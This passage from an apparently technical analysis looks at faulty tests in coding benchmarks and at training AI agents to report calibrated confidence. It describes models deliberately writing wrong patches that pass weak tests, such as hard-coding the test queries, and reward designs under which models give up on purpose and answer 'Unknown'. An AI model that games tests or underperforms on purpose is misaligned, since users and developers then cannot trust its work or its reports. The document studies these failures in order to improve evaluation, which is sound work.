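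In other tasks, the instructions were incomplete. One, from the vulnerability scanner vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the test requires the folder's name without the ".app" ending, such as "Sample" for "Sample.app". The original instructions did not say to drop the ending, and every agent failed. After Dan and colleagues added this detail, all five systems they tested passed.

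They repaired tasks by adding what the tests required to the instructions, never by changing a hidden test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the repair only if that solution passed. They generally removed a task if the fault lay in its tests.

### How much of the gap the tests could explain

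Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor OpenAI combined their figures, but simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much of the gap faulty tests could explain. Suppose that 30% of the tasks wrongly rejected a correct patch from each model, and that every patch that passed was correct. Adding 30 points to each pass rate gives the highest possible share of correct patches:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
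|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Highest possible share correct | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Remaining overconfidence | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

All three models would still be overconfident, though GPT and Claude only slightly. The assumption also favors the models, because it requires each of them to have written a correct patch for every broken task and had it rejected. OpenAI's 30% includes tasks whose main defect is low test coverage, which lets wrong patches pass and inflates the pass rate.

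However, the limit depends on the 30% figure being accurate. If the engineers' 34.1% is used instead, Claude's remaining gap disappears and GPT's shrinks to 4 points. A random sample of 100 tasks could also easily contain four more broken ones than average.

The count from V2 gives a much weaker limit. Its first three categories, in which correct patches can fail, cover 403 of the 731 tasks, or 55%. If the tests for all 403 had rejected a correct patch, the share of correct patches could be as high as 90% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 82% for Claude, and none of them would be overconfident on average. It is very unlikely that all 403 did, because many of the repairs were precautions and some of the faults occur only on certain machines. But the published counts alone can't prove that the models were overconfident about whether their code worked.

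Even allowing for faulty tests, the agents were probably overconfident. Their confidence only weakly distinguished successes from failures, and in the bug-finding example, the OpenLibrary task, the ordinary assessment missed a fault that was visible in the code. Gemini's average confidence of 99% before starting is also hard to defend on any plausible count of faulty tests.

Regrading the original patches with V2 would correct failures caused by the grading software. But where Dan and colleagues added a missing requirement to the instructions, the tests still enforce it, so an old patch that ignored it would fail again. To settle those cases, someone would have to loosen the tests or have engineers read the patches.

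Repeating the study on V2 with the strongest current models wouldn't help much either. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2's 642 tasks, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated if it always stated 99% confidence, and its four failures are too few for a useful AUROC. A weaker model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which fails about 80 tasks, would provide a better test.

### Wrong patches that V2 accepts

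The repairs removed many causes of false fails but did less to prevent false passes. Dan and colleagues' engineers did not write new tests, so when they found tasks whose tests checked too little, they removed all but one of them. Tasks whose weak tests they missed are still in the set.

Rajan checked a sample of 100 V2 tasks for tests that accept wrong patches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, once with only the information an agent normally has and once with the tests as well. On 23 tasks, it produced at least one wrong patch that passed. One such patch replaced a program for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another made a security option reject only the two arguments used in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan has a new test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

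In another 35 tasks, the tests accepted a patch whose correctness remained unclear. Sonnet also had only one attempt at each task in each setting, so Rajan regards the count of 23 as a lower bound. Models alone judged which patches were wrong, and no human checked their judgments.

The 23% is a share of tasks, not of passing patches, and the two figures can be very different. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found wrong patches that pass on 8% of tasks, but confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches as wrong. The 0.9% is a lower bound, and estimates vary widely with the method. Yao and colleagues' TESTJACK refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, using different models and a different rule for confirming errors.

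### How label errors lower the AUROC

Faulty tests also make agents look worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Let α be the share of passing patches that are wrong, and β the share of failing patches that are correct. These differ from a, which is a share of the correct patches, and b, which is a share of the wrong ones. Let A be the true AUROC, which a perfect check would give.

To measure the observed AUROC, a researcher compares one patch that passed with one that failed. The pair can be of four kinds. With α = 0.25, β = 0.30 and A = 0.80:

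| Patch that passed | Patch that failed | Share of pairs | Chance that the passing patch has the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | (1 − α)(1 − β) = 0.525 | A = 0.80 |
| Wrong | Correct | αβ = 0.075 | 1 − A = 0.20 |
| Correct | Correct | (1 − α)β = 0.225 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | α(1 − β) = 0.175 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives 0.635. In general,

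observed AUROC = (1 − α − β) × A + (α + β)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the same formula for any data with two classes and faulty labels. Under this formula, an agent with fairly good discrimination can appear only slightly better than chance. At these error rates, even a perfect agent would score only 0.725. An agent that guesses still scores 0.5, so label errors of this kind can't make it appear to discriminate.

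The formula assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated to the agent's estimate, both among correct patches and among wrong ones. For example, correct patches that fail the tests must have received the same distribution of estimates as correct patches that pass. The formula also assumes that α and β add up to less than 1.

We can apply the same invented error rates to all three models to see what this could mean for Kaddour and colleagues' results. The 0.25 is close to the share of passing patches in SWE-Gym that Zhang and colleagues found to be wrong, and the 0.30 is a guess.

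| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Patches that are correct | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Observed AUROC, finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| True AUROC, finished patch | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

In this example, the correction lowers the models' measured overconfidence from 38, 55 and 34 points to 27, 37 and 19. GPT and Claude are noticeably better at judging patches than they seemed, while Gemini is still close to guessing. But the correction also increases the uncertainty. GPT's interval widens from 0.46–0.70 to 0.41–0.94, which is too wide to show whether the agent is poor or excellent.

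### When the errors are not random

The formula's assumption is probably false for coding tasks, because faulty tests affect some tasks much more than others. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which also estimates the AUROC from faulty labels, warns that its simple error model does not cover errors that depend on the individual case.

Results from SWE-bench Verified suggest that they do. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares three model judges' verdicts on 35 agents' patches with the test results. The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if few other agents had solved the same issue. Their acceptance rate for failed patches was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all the others had solved, or 20 to 24 points higher after adjusting for the agent and the project. Some of those failed patches may be correct, since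 over-strict tests are most common on tasks that agents rarely solve. But subtle mistakes on hard tasks may also be harder for a judge to spot.

The observed AUROC will be even lower than the formula predicts if an agent is most confident in the correct patches that the tests reject, but it can be too high if the agent recognises tasks with faulty tests. For example, suppose an agent solves 31% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the others, as the top submissions did on average. If it gave one probability for every flagged task and a higher one for every other task, without looking at its patches, its AUROC would be 0.77. That is nearly as high as the lowest figure for the method based on past attempts, though part of it would reflect the tasks' difficulty.

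If the errors are random, AUROC can still fairly compare two methods on the same patches. Menon and colleagues show that whichever method scores higher with the faulty labels also scores higher with the true ones. The bug search that raised Claude's observed AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 would therefore be an improvement, unless the measured difference is due to chance.

Calibration is not protected in this way. In the example with invented error rates, training GPT on the test results would at first make its predictions more accurate, by lowering their average from 73% towards 46%, the share of patches that are correct. But the reward would keep favouring lower predictions until the average reached 35%, which is 11 points too low, so GPT would learn to underestimate how often its code works. Gemini's average would end up 18 points too low and Claude's 15.

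## Training calibrated confidence on test outcomes

Kaddour and colleagues measured agents' confidence but did not train it. Other researchers train models to state calibrated probabilities, using test results as the labels for code. This training brings the stated probabilities much closer to the share of programs that pass. It also makes errors in the tests more important, because a well-trained model reproduces them in its stated probabilities.

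### One reward or two

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the model's whole output a single reward, y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and c is the stated probability of passing. Training therefore reinforces or discourages the answer and the stated probability together. If two attempts at a task both pass, one with a stated probability of 0.9 earns 0.99 and one with 0.3 earns 0.51. GRPO then makes everything in the first attempt more likely and everything in the second less likely, including the code, although both programs pass.

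*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* presents a theoretical argument that combining correctness and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy. Training for correctness alone tends to raise confidence. In one run on mathematics problems, it raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. If the model is already overconfident, a calibration term rewards lower confidence, which conflicts with the correctness term.

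The paper's method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), keeps them apart. The model writes its answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. DCPO calculates one advantage from correctness, which it applies only to the answer, and another from the confidence, which it applies only to the confidence. In the example above, it would treat the two programs equally and adjust only their confidences, 0.9 and 0.3.

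The code experiment used Qwen3-8B and about 90 training steps, with eight attempts per group. The training labels came from a collection called PrimeIntellect-verifier. The evaluation labels came from the tests of LiveCodeBench (versions 5 and 6) and HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the calibration error in brackets:

| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | HumanEval+ |
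|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% (0.48) | 19.6% (0.46) | 90.2% (0.08) |
| Correctness only | 32.0% (0.39) | 27.8% (0.39) | 94.4% (0.08) |
| RLCR | 26.7% (0.23) | 24.8% (0.29) | 93.1% (0.04) |
| DCPO | 31.4% (0.22) | 28.3% (0.27) | 94.7% (0.03) |

RLCR and DCPO improved calibration by similar amounts, but RLCR lost much of the gain in coding skill, while DCPO kept nearly all of it. Both also made confidence more informative, with an AUROC on LiveCodeBench v5 of 0.79 for RLCR and 0.80 for DCPO, compared with 0.69 after training for correctness only. Calibration error on contest problems was still large, at above 0.2.

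All these figures measure agreement with a test suite. HumanEval+ is the most demanding of the three, with about 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval. Gupta and Joshi report that the extra tests lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. An error of 0.03 against this suite is encouraging, but a model that solves 94.7% of the problems could do as well by stating 95% confidence every time.

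DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw, in that it can favor overconfidence. The reward is minus the distance between the model's stated confidence and a target halfway between the attempt's own result and the group's pass rate. Suppose 60% of attempts at a task pass and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for an attempt that passes and 0.3 for one that fails. Stating 0.6 misses the target by 0.24 on average, while stating 0.8 misses it by 0.20, so the model does best by stating 0.8. Tan and colleagues note that the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. The paper's own theorem about calibration assumes a proper one. DCPO still came out slightly better calibrated than RLCR, perhaps because 90 steps are too few for the model to reach the optimum under either reward.

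### Rewards that favour giving up

Tan and colleagues compared reward functions by training small models on question answering and mathematics. They worked out which functions give a model a reason to fail on purpose, then checked whether the models did.

If the weight on the Brier term is too large, a model can get more reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. Suppose the reward is y − k(c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, c is the model's stated confidence, and k is the weight. A model that states its true chance of success, q, gets an average reward of q − kq(1 − q). With k = 1, as in RLCR, this is q², so a better chance of success always increases the average reward. With k = 2, it is q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is between 0 and 0.5. The model would then get more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence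 of 0, for which the reward is 0.

Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the formula predicts. On the hardest questions in one question-answering set, it answered 21.0% correctly when rewarded for correctness alone, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy with k = 2 fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A coding model could similarly submit an empty patch and report a confidence of 0.

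Over-strict tests would make this worse. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of being correct, and the tests reject 20% of correct patches but never accept a wrong one. The patch then has a 48% chance of passing. With k = 2, the model would get more reward by submitting an empty patch, even though its real patch is probably correct. With k = 1, it has no such incentive, because a patch that is more likely to be correct is still more likely to pass.

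Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. All these rewards are proper, so a model still does best under each of them by stating its chance of passing the tests. The choice of reward affects only how far and in which direction an imperfectly trained model misses that number, so a developer can't rely on a reward that is lenient on overconfidence to offset over-strict tests. Tan and colleagues list noise in the correctness check among their limitations and warn that it may carry over into the confidence estimates. None of their experiments involved code.

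### How much noise a coding reward tolerates

Several studies have found that models learn to code, or to solve mathematics problems, from surprisingly unreliable rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they picked groups of attempts at random and swapped passes and failures for every test result in them.

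Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. With up to 20% of groups reversed, its average score stayed within 0.01 of that. The loss was about 0.02 at 30% and much larger from 40% upwards. Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The uncertainty at 20% noise is larger than the measured loss, with a 95% interval running from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

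Reversing a whole group does limited damage because it exactly reverses the group's advantages. If 10% of groups are reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing individual attempts at the same rate did more harm because it scrambles the ranking within a group. It lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

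Rad and colleagues use the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs, 1 − a − b, to predict how much such noise slows learning. A gap of 0.5 should roughly double the number of training steps. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the gap is 0.7, so training should take about 1.4 times as long.

Noise does more harm in real training runs. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' code experiments, at a gap of 0.3, the model scored 20.8 without noise, 16.0 when most errors were false fails, and 14.6 when most were false passes. Their survey also cites a mathematics experiment in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while the performance of a model from another family collapsed when 30% were reversed.

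Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time a problem came up, so a problem misgraded once would usually get the right grade the next time. They say their results don't establish tolerance of persistent errors, the kind that over-strict tests produce. When they replaced the tests with a small language model acting as judge, whose mistakes depend on the code it reads, the best score was only 0.704. A larger judge brought it back to 0.871.

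### Why the tolerance does not carry over

Suppose one patch has a 90% chance of being correct and another has a 60% chance, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 as before. Their chances of passing are 73% and 52%, so a coding reward still favours the better patch. But a model trained to predict the test results would state 0.73 and 0.52, which are 17 and 8 points too low as estimates of correctness.

The same thing would happen in Plesner and colleagues' experiment if the model also stated its confidence. With 15% of groups reversed, the model solved 81.6% of problems at its best, against 81.4% without noise. If each verdict on such a model's programs had a 15% chance of being reversed, about 72% of the programs would be marked as passing. The Brier reward would then train the model's average confidence towards 72%, almost 10 points below its actual success rate, even though the noise had no visible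 effect on its coding.

A better scoring rule can't prevent this. The Brier reward is *strictly* proper, which means that exactly one stated confidence gets the highest average reward. With noisy labels, that confidence is q, so stating p gets a lower reward on average.

GRPO protects a coding reward from random errors in test outcomes, but it doesn't protect a stated probability. These errors shift average rewards and shrink the difference between those for correct and wrong programs. GRPO cancels any common shift or change of scale when it calculates the advantages. The Brier reward compares the stated probability with 0 or 1 before that step, so GRPO leaves a stated probability of 0.73 unchanged.

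The gap in Rad and colleagues' theory is the share of correct patches that the tests accept minus the share of wrong patches they accept. It is also not enough to determine what confidence a model learns to state. The gap is 0.7 for tests that reject 30% of correct patches and accept no wrong ones, and also for tests that accept 30% of wrong patches and reject no correct ones. Under the theory, a model learns to code equally fast from both. But if it is 90% sure that a patch is correct, the first tests train it to state a confidence of 0.63 and the second train it to state 0.93.

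### Recovering p from q

If the two error rates are known and the same for every task, a developer can reverse the distortion. The chance of passing is q = b + (1 − a − b)p, so

p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

For a stated probability of 0.45, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this gives (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.5, the original chance that the patch was correct. The conversion needs no further training, but it assumes the model forecasts the test results accurately. It also turns a 7-point error in q into a 10-point error in p. A stated 0.05 becomes −0.07, which the developer would have to round up to 0.

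A developer could instead correct the outcomes during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same formula to each verdict and call this *backward correction*. At these error rates, a pass counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a failure as (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. On average, a correct patch, which passes 80% of the time, then scores exactly 1 and a wrong patch scores 0.

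Cai and colleagues designed this correction for rewards on answers, but it should work for confidence too. If the corrected number replaces y in the Brier reward, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the average corrected number as its confidence. For patches that pass 45% of the time, that average is 0.45 × 1.29 − 0.55 × 0.14 ≈ 0.5. The correction makes the reward noisier, because the corrected outcomes have about twice the variance of the original ones.

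Their second method, *forward correction*, weights the updates instead and needs only the false-fail rate. With a = 0.2, it gives each passing answer a weight of 0.2 and each failing answer a weight of −0.8. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. This helps when nobody knows how many wrong answers the checker accepts. Forward correction has no equivalent for confidence, because recovering p from q requires both rates.

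Cai and colleagues' main experiments used mathematics problems and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They added artificial errors at the rates used here (a = 0.2 and b = 0.1), and both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training without errors. Backward correction worked less well when they used error rates above the true ones, because dividing by too small a number amplifies the noise. Forward correction was less sensitive to such overestimates.

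They also tried checker errors that depended on the answer's format and recurred whenever the model gave the same answer. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without a correction lowered the model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This suggests that a rough correction can help even when the error rates vary. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover the model's probabilities.

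### The same forecast for a good patch and a bad one

Varying error rates are a much more serious problem for probabilities. The two tasks below have different flaws:

| Task | a | b | Chance that the patch works (p) | Chance that it passes (q) | Corrected with a = 0.2, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Low-coverage tests | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

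A perfect forecaster of test results would state 0.45 for both patches, even though a user should almost certainly keep the first and discard the second. Correcting for average error rates doesn't separate them, because it changes both numbers to 0.5. The forecasts can also rank patches in the wrong order. A patch for the second task with a 20% chance of working would pass the tests 52% of the time, so it would rank above the first task's patch, which has a 90% chance of working but passes only 45% of the time.

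Using each task's own error rates would solve the problem for these two tasks, but a user's task usually has no hidden tests and so no error rates to put into the formula. The model would still state a number as if such tests existed, based on how the tests behaved in similar-looking training tasks.

### Auditing a sample

To estimate a and b, a developer can have engineers check some patches by hand. Suppose 450 of 1,000 patches pass and 550 fail. The engineers check 100 from each group and find 11 wrong patches among the passes and 18 correct ones among the failures. Scaled up, that is about 50 wrong patches that passed and 100 correct patches that failed. About 500 patches are therefore correct and 500 wrong, so a is about 0.2 (100/500) and b is about 0.1 (50/500). If the engineers judge correctly, these 200 checks are typically enough to put the corrected value for a stated 0.45 within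 about 3 points of the truth.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate in a similar way during training. They have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers and keep a running average of how often it marks them correct. Combined with forward correction, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.1% with the original checker to 43.1%. Using the small model to change individual verdicts, without the correction, gave only 39.3%. The method treats every accepted answer as correct. This is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for tests, so a developer working with code would have to recheck a sample of the passing solutions too.

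The estimate is only as accurate as the people or models doing the checking. In the SWE-Gym audit, for example, human checkers disagreed with some of the models' verdicts on false passes. The rates also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model-based checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. If tests behave similarly, a developer would have to repeat the audit several times during a long training run.

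### Leaving doubtful tasks unscored

A developer can also avoid the correction by not using suspect tests as labels. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this when they replaced flawed SWE-Gym tasks with sound ones. Their model gained more from training, but they rewarded only its code, not its assessment of the code.

DCPO calculates separate advantages for the answer and the confidence, so a developer training confidence wouldn't have to remove doubtful tasks. The developer could keep rewarding the code on every task and set the confidence advantage to zero on the doubtful ones. The model would still learn from the useful part of a noisy coding reward, and the reward's errors would stay out of its stated probabilities.

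The benefit of removing flawed tasks depends on how accurately they can be identified. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges flagged 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, and that the model's patches are correct 80% of the time on all tasks. Only 64% of the patches would pass, so training would make the model underconfident by 16 percentage points. Removing the tasks flagged by equally accurate judges would leave 790, of which 22 are flawed. The pass rate across those 790 tasks would be 78%, reducing the bias to 2 points.

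The developer has to decide whether to score a task before anyone looks at the results. A patch that passes over-strict tests probably works, but if the developer scores the passes on such a task and ignores the failures, every scored outcome is a 1, and the model gets the most reward by always stating 100%.

Over-strict tests are often paired with vague issues, because the issue omits something the tests require. Leaving those tasks unscored gives the model little practice in judging its work on vague requests, which users make all the time.

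### Asking two questions

RLCR and DCPO both train a model to report a single confidence. A developer could instead have the model report two estimates, one of the chance that the code will pass the hidden tests and one of the chance that it does what the user asked. The developer would use the test results to score only the first. Scoring the second would require a better check, such as an engineer's review or a much stronger test suite, on a smaller number of tasks.

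For the SymPy patch that skips the check for imaginary coordinates, the model could then state a 60% chance of passing and a 5% chance of working. The 60% estimate earns the best available forecasting reward. The 5% estimate doesn't reduce the model's reward if it goes unchecked, and it earns a high reward if an engineer confirms the bug. The model can therefore predict the result of a lenient test and still report that the patch probably doesn't work, and the developer can show the user only the 5% estimate.

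DCPO would extend naturally to a third part of the output with its own advantage. Models also seem to learn such formats easily. In the mathematics experiments, the share of outputs that broke the required format fell from 1.6% to about 0.2% within 40 steps.

The harder problem is the amount of work needed to check the second answer. GRPO trains on differences within a group, so if eight attempts produce eight different patches, an engineer has to review all eight. It would take less work to have the model judge a single patch eight times, because one review would then score all eight judgments. The developer should pick the patches for review at random and only after the model has answered, so that the model can't learn to be careful only when it expects a review.

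If few patches get a review, the second answer may follow the first. Both come from the same model, and training on thousands of test results could change how it answers any question about its code. Keeping the advantages separate controls which words each reward applies to, but the updates still change weights that both answers depend on. The strength of this effect can't be worked out from the formulas, so it would have to be measured.

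MBPP would be an easy place to start because it already has two test suites. The original tests could score the model's forecast of whether its code will pass, and the extra tests in MBPP+ could score its judgment of whether the code is correct. In Zhang's training runs with the weak tests, adding the extra tests lowered the pass rate by about 9 points. A model that had learned to distinguish the two questions should therefore give answers that differ by about 9 points on average, and by much more on the exercises with the weakest tests. The extra tests also reject some correct code, so an engineer would still have to check some of the model's judgments of correctness against the code itself.

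## Using confident disagreement to find bad tests

Developers have to find bad tests before they can repair them or leave them unscored. Failure counts help, and OpenAI relied on them when it audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing. But a hard task and a task with wrong tests may have the same pass rate. The model's stated confidence might help to tell them apart. If a model is confident that its patch works and the tests fail, either the model is mistaken or the tests are too strict. If it reports a specific bug and the tests pass, either it has misread the code or the tests check too little.

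None of the coding studies discussed so far used a model's trained confidence to look for bad tests. The case for trying it rests on a general method for finding mislabelled data and on studies of how reliably models can confirm that a suspect test is bad.

### How much a surprise reveals

Suppose again that tests reject 20% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 patches that each have a 90% chance of being correct, about 18 are correct but fail and 9 are wrong and fail, so two-thirds of the failures are caused by test errors. If each patch has a 50% chance instead, about 10 correct patches and 45 wrong ones fail, and test errors cause only 18% of the failures. Surprising passes are also more likely to be test errors. Among patches with a 5% chance of being correct, about 70% of those that pass are wrong, compared with 11% for patches with a 50% chance.

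These figures assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns 90% to patches that are correct half the time, only 18% of its confident failures are false fails, and the rest are patches that really are wrong. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied were also overconfident, and a list of their confident failures would have included most of their failures.

### Confident learning

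In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe a way to find wrong labels using only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities. For each class, they set a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives that class among examples with that label. An example is suspect if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, they choose the most probable. They count the suspects for each pair of labels and use the counts to estimate how often each kind of mislabelling occurs. They then remove the likely errors and train a new model on the rest. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

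For hidden tests, the two classes are "pass" and "fail". Suppose a model gave passing patches an average 80% chance of passing, and failing patches an average 40% chance of failing. A failing patch is then suspect if the model gave it at least an 80% chance of passing, and a passing patch is suspect if the model gave it at least a 40% chance of failing.

This kind of threshold partly corrects for overconfidence, because if a model states about 95% for nearly every patch, the threshold for a suspicious failure rises to about 95%. But it can't make up for poor discrimination between passing and failing patches. If the model gives both the same range of probabilities, roughly half the failures will still reach the threshold.

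The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For code, this would mean that every correct patch is equally likely to fail, whatever the task. That is clearly untrue, because correct patches fail more often on tasks with over-strict tests. Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method can find every label error under certain conditions, but the proof has little bearing on hidden tests. Even for photographs, the method may flag the wrong examples. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the errors found by confident learning did not match those that people recognised.

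The probabilities must also come from a model that has not trained on the labels in question. A model rewarded for predicting the tests on the pylint task would learn to expect a failure there, and the disagreement that could expose the test would disappear. A developer can split the tasks into five groups, train on four, have the model assess the fifth, and repeat this for each group. Keeping each project within one group would help, since tests from the same project are often written in similar ways.

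Even then, the model may have learned from other projects that tests often demand exact wording. The better it predicts failures caused by such tests, the fewer bad tests its confident disagreement will reveal. Asking the model separately whether the code works and whether it will pass could avoid this. If it gave a patch a 90% chance of working but a 30% chance of passing, the tests would be suspect before anyone ran them.

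### Ranking tasks

Because a bad test affects every attempt at a task, it makes sense to rank whole tasks. A simple score is the model's average stated chance of success minus the share of its attempts that pass. In this invented example, a model attempts each of six tasks eight times:

| Task | Average stated chance | Passed | Difference | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 of 8 | +90 points | The test requires wording that the issue omits |
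| B | 85% | 2 of 8 | +60 points | The model keeps making the same mistake |
| C | 80% | 4 of 8 | +30 points | The test accepts only one of two reasonable designs |
| D | 30% | 2 of 8 | +5 points | The task is hard and the tests are sound |
| E | 75% | 6 of 8 | 0 points | The task is easy and the tests are sound |
| F | 35% | 8 of 8 | −65 points | The tests never run the case the model reported as broken |

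Over-strict tests should rank near the top of such a list and low-coverage tests near the bottom. Task B is a false alarm, yet it ranks above task C, whose test is at fault. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a task's tests reject two good patches that the model rated as likely correct and accept two bad ones that it rated as likely wrong, the average difference could be close to zero. A reviewer should therefore also look at individual patches where the model's rating and the test result strongly disagree.

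### Reducing false alarms

An overconfident model produces large differences between predicted and actual pass rates on sound tasks too. Gemini's average prediction in Kaddour and colleagues' study was 55 points above its pass rate, so a difference of 55 points would be ordinary for that model. Comparing each task with others on which the same model was equally confident is more informative. Suppose that patches rated at 85% to 90% usually pass half the time. Task A, with a pass rate of 0%, is then 50 points below the usual rate, while task B, at 25%, is only 25 points below.

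More failed attempts by the same model add little evidence that a task's tests are bad if the model misunderstands the task in the same way each time. Failures by models from different developers are better evidence. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, and a confident model fails 30% of the other tasks. If one confident model fails a task, the chance that its tests are bad is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. If three such models fail it and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 80%. In practice it would be lower, because models learn from much of the same text and often share misconceptions.

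A developer can also ask for a counterexample instead of a number. For a patch that passed, the model would have to give an input, the result the issue requires and the result the patch produces. The program can then run the patch on that input, which wouldn't be possible with only a vague worry about edge cases. In Kaddour and colleagues' bug search, the agent made a claim of this kind about OpenLibrary when it named the function that would leave out the new identifier.

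### Proving that a wrong patch passed

The most direct proof of a false pass is a test, like those from TESTJACK, that checks something the issue requires and that the gold patch passes but the suspect patch fails. Yao and colleagues refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) this way. The rate was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the latter figure comes from only 28 attempts at two tasks.

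One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, which requires a new column in the database. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch finds the images but never creates the column. The official test passes because it only checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. TESTJACK's test sets up a temporary database and checks for the column. The gold patch passes this test and GPT-5.6 Sol's patch fails it, so the refutation doesn't depend on confidence.

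TESTJACK audits every passing patch, regardless of how the model assessed it. On three of the benchmarks, the reported costs imply about $9 per patch. A cheaper version audits randomly chosen patches and runs each confirmed test on the task's other patches. It found 72.4% of the wrong passes that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost. Yao and colleagues point out that random selection wastes effort on sound patches, so a model's low assessments of its own patches could help choose which ones to audit first.

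Zhang's MBPP experiment gives a rough idea of the benefit. Reviewing only the passing solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated below 50% would have taken a sixth of the work of reviewing them all and found 29% of the suspected false passes. That is better than chance, but it misses most of them. DeepSeek wasn't specially trained to state its confidence, so a model that was might do better.

A test that passes on the gold patch can still be unfair. One task is to change Textual, a library for text-based interfaces, so that a log stops scrolling when the user moves away from the end. The task introduces a flag called `is_following_end` but doesn't specify its value when automatic scrolling is off. The gold patch initially sets it to false. All 30 patches that Yao and colleagues audited set it to true, which is just as reasonable. TESTJACK generated a test that passes on the gold patch and fails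 on all 30. A developer who added this test to a training set would introduce a new over-strict test.

In such cases, Yao and colleagues check how many models usually ignore the unstated requirement. If more than half do, they blame the task description and don't count the test against the patches. They acknowledge that this can excuse real faults, because models may identify an unstated requirement and still skip it if training never rewarded them for untested behaviour. This matters for the version that uses fewer resources, because the full audit confirmed fewer than half of its refutations, and Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

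### Why confident failures are harder to settle

TESTJACK assumes that the official tests check only what the task requires, and it doesn't look for over-strict ones. The gold patch can't reveal an over-strict test because it always passes the official tests.

When a model is confident in an attempt that fails the hidden tests, the attempt may be evidence that the tests are bad, like the patches that models wrote for the SWE-Gym audit. But someone still has to judge whether the attempt does what the user asked, unless a trustworthy independent test exists.

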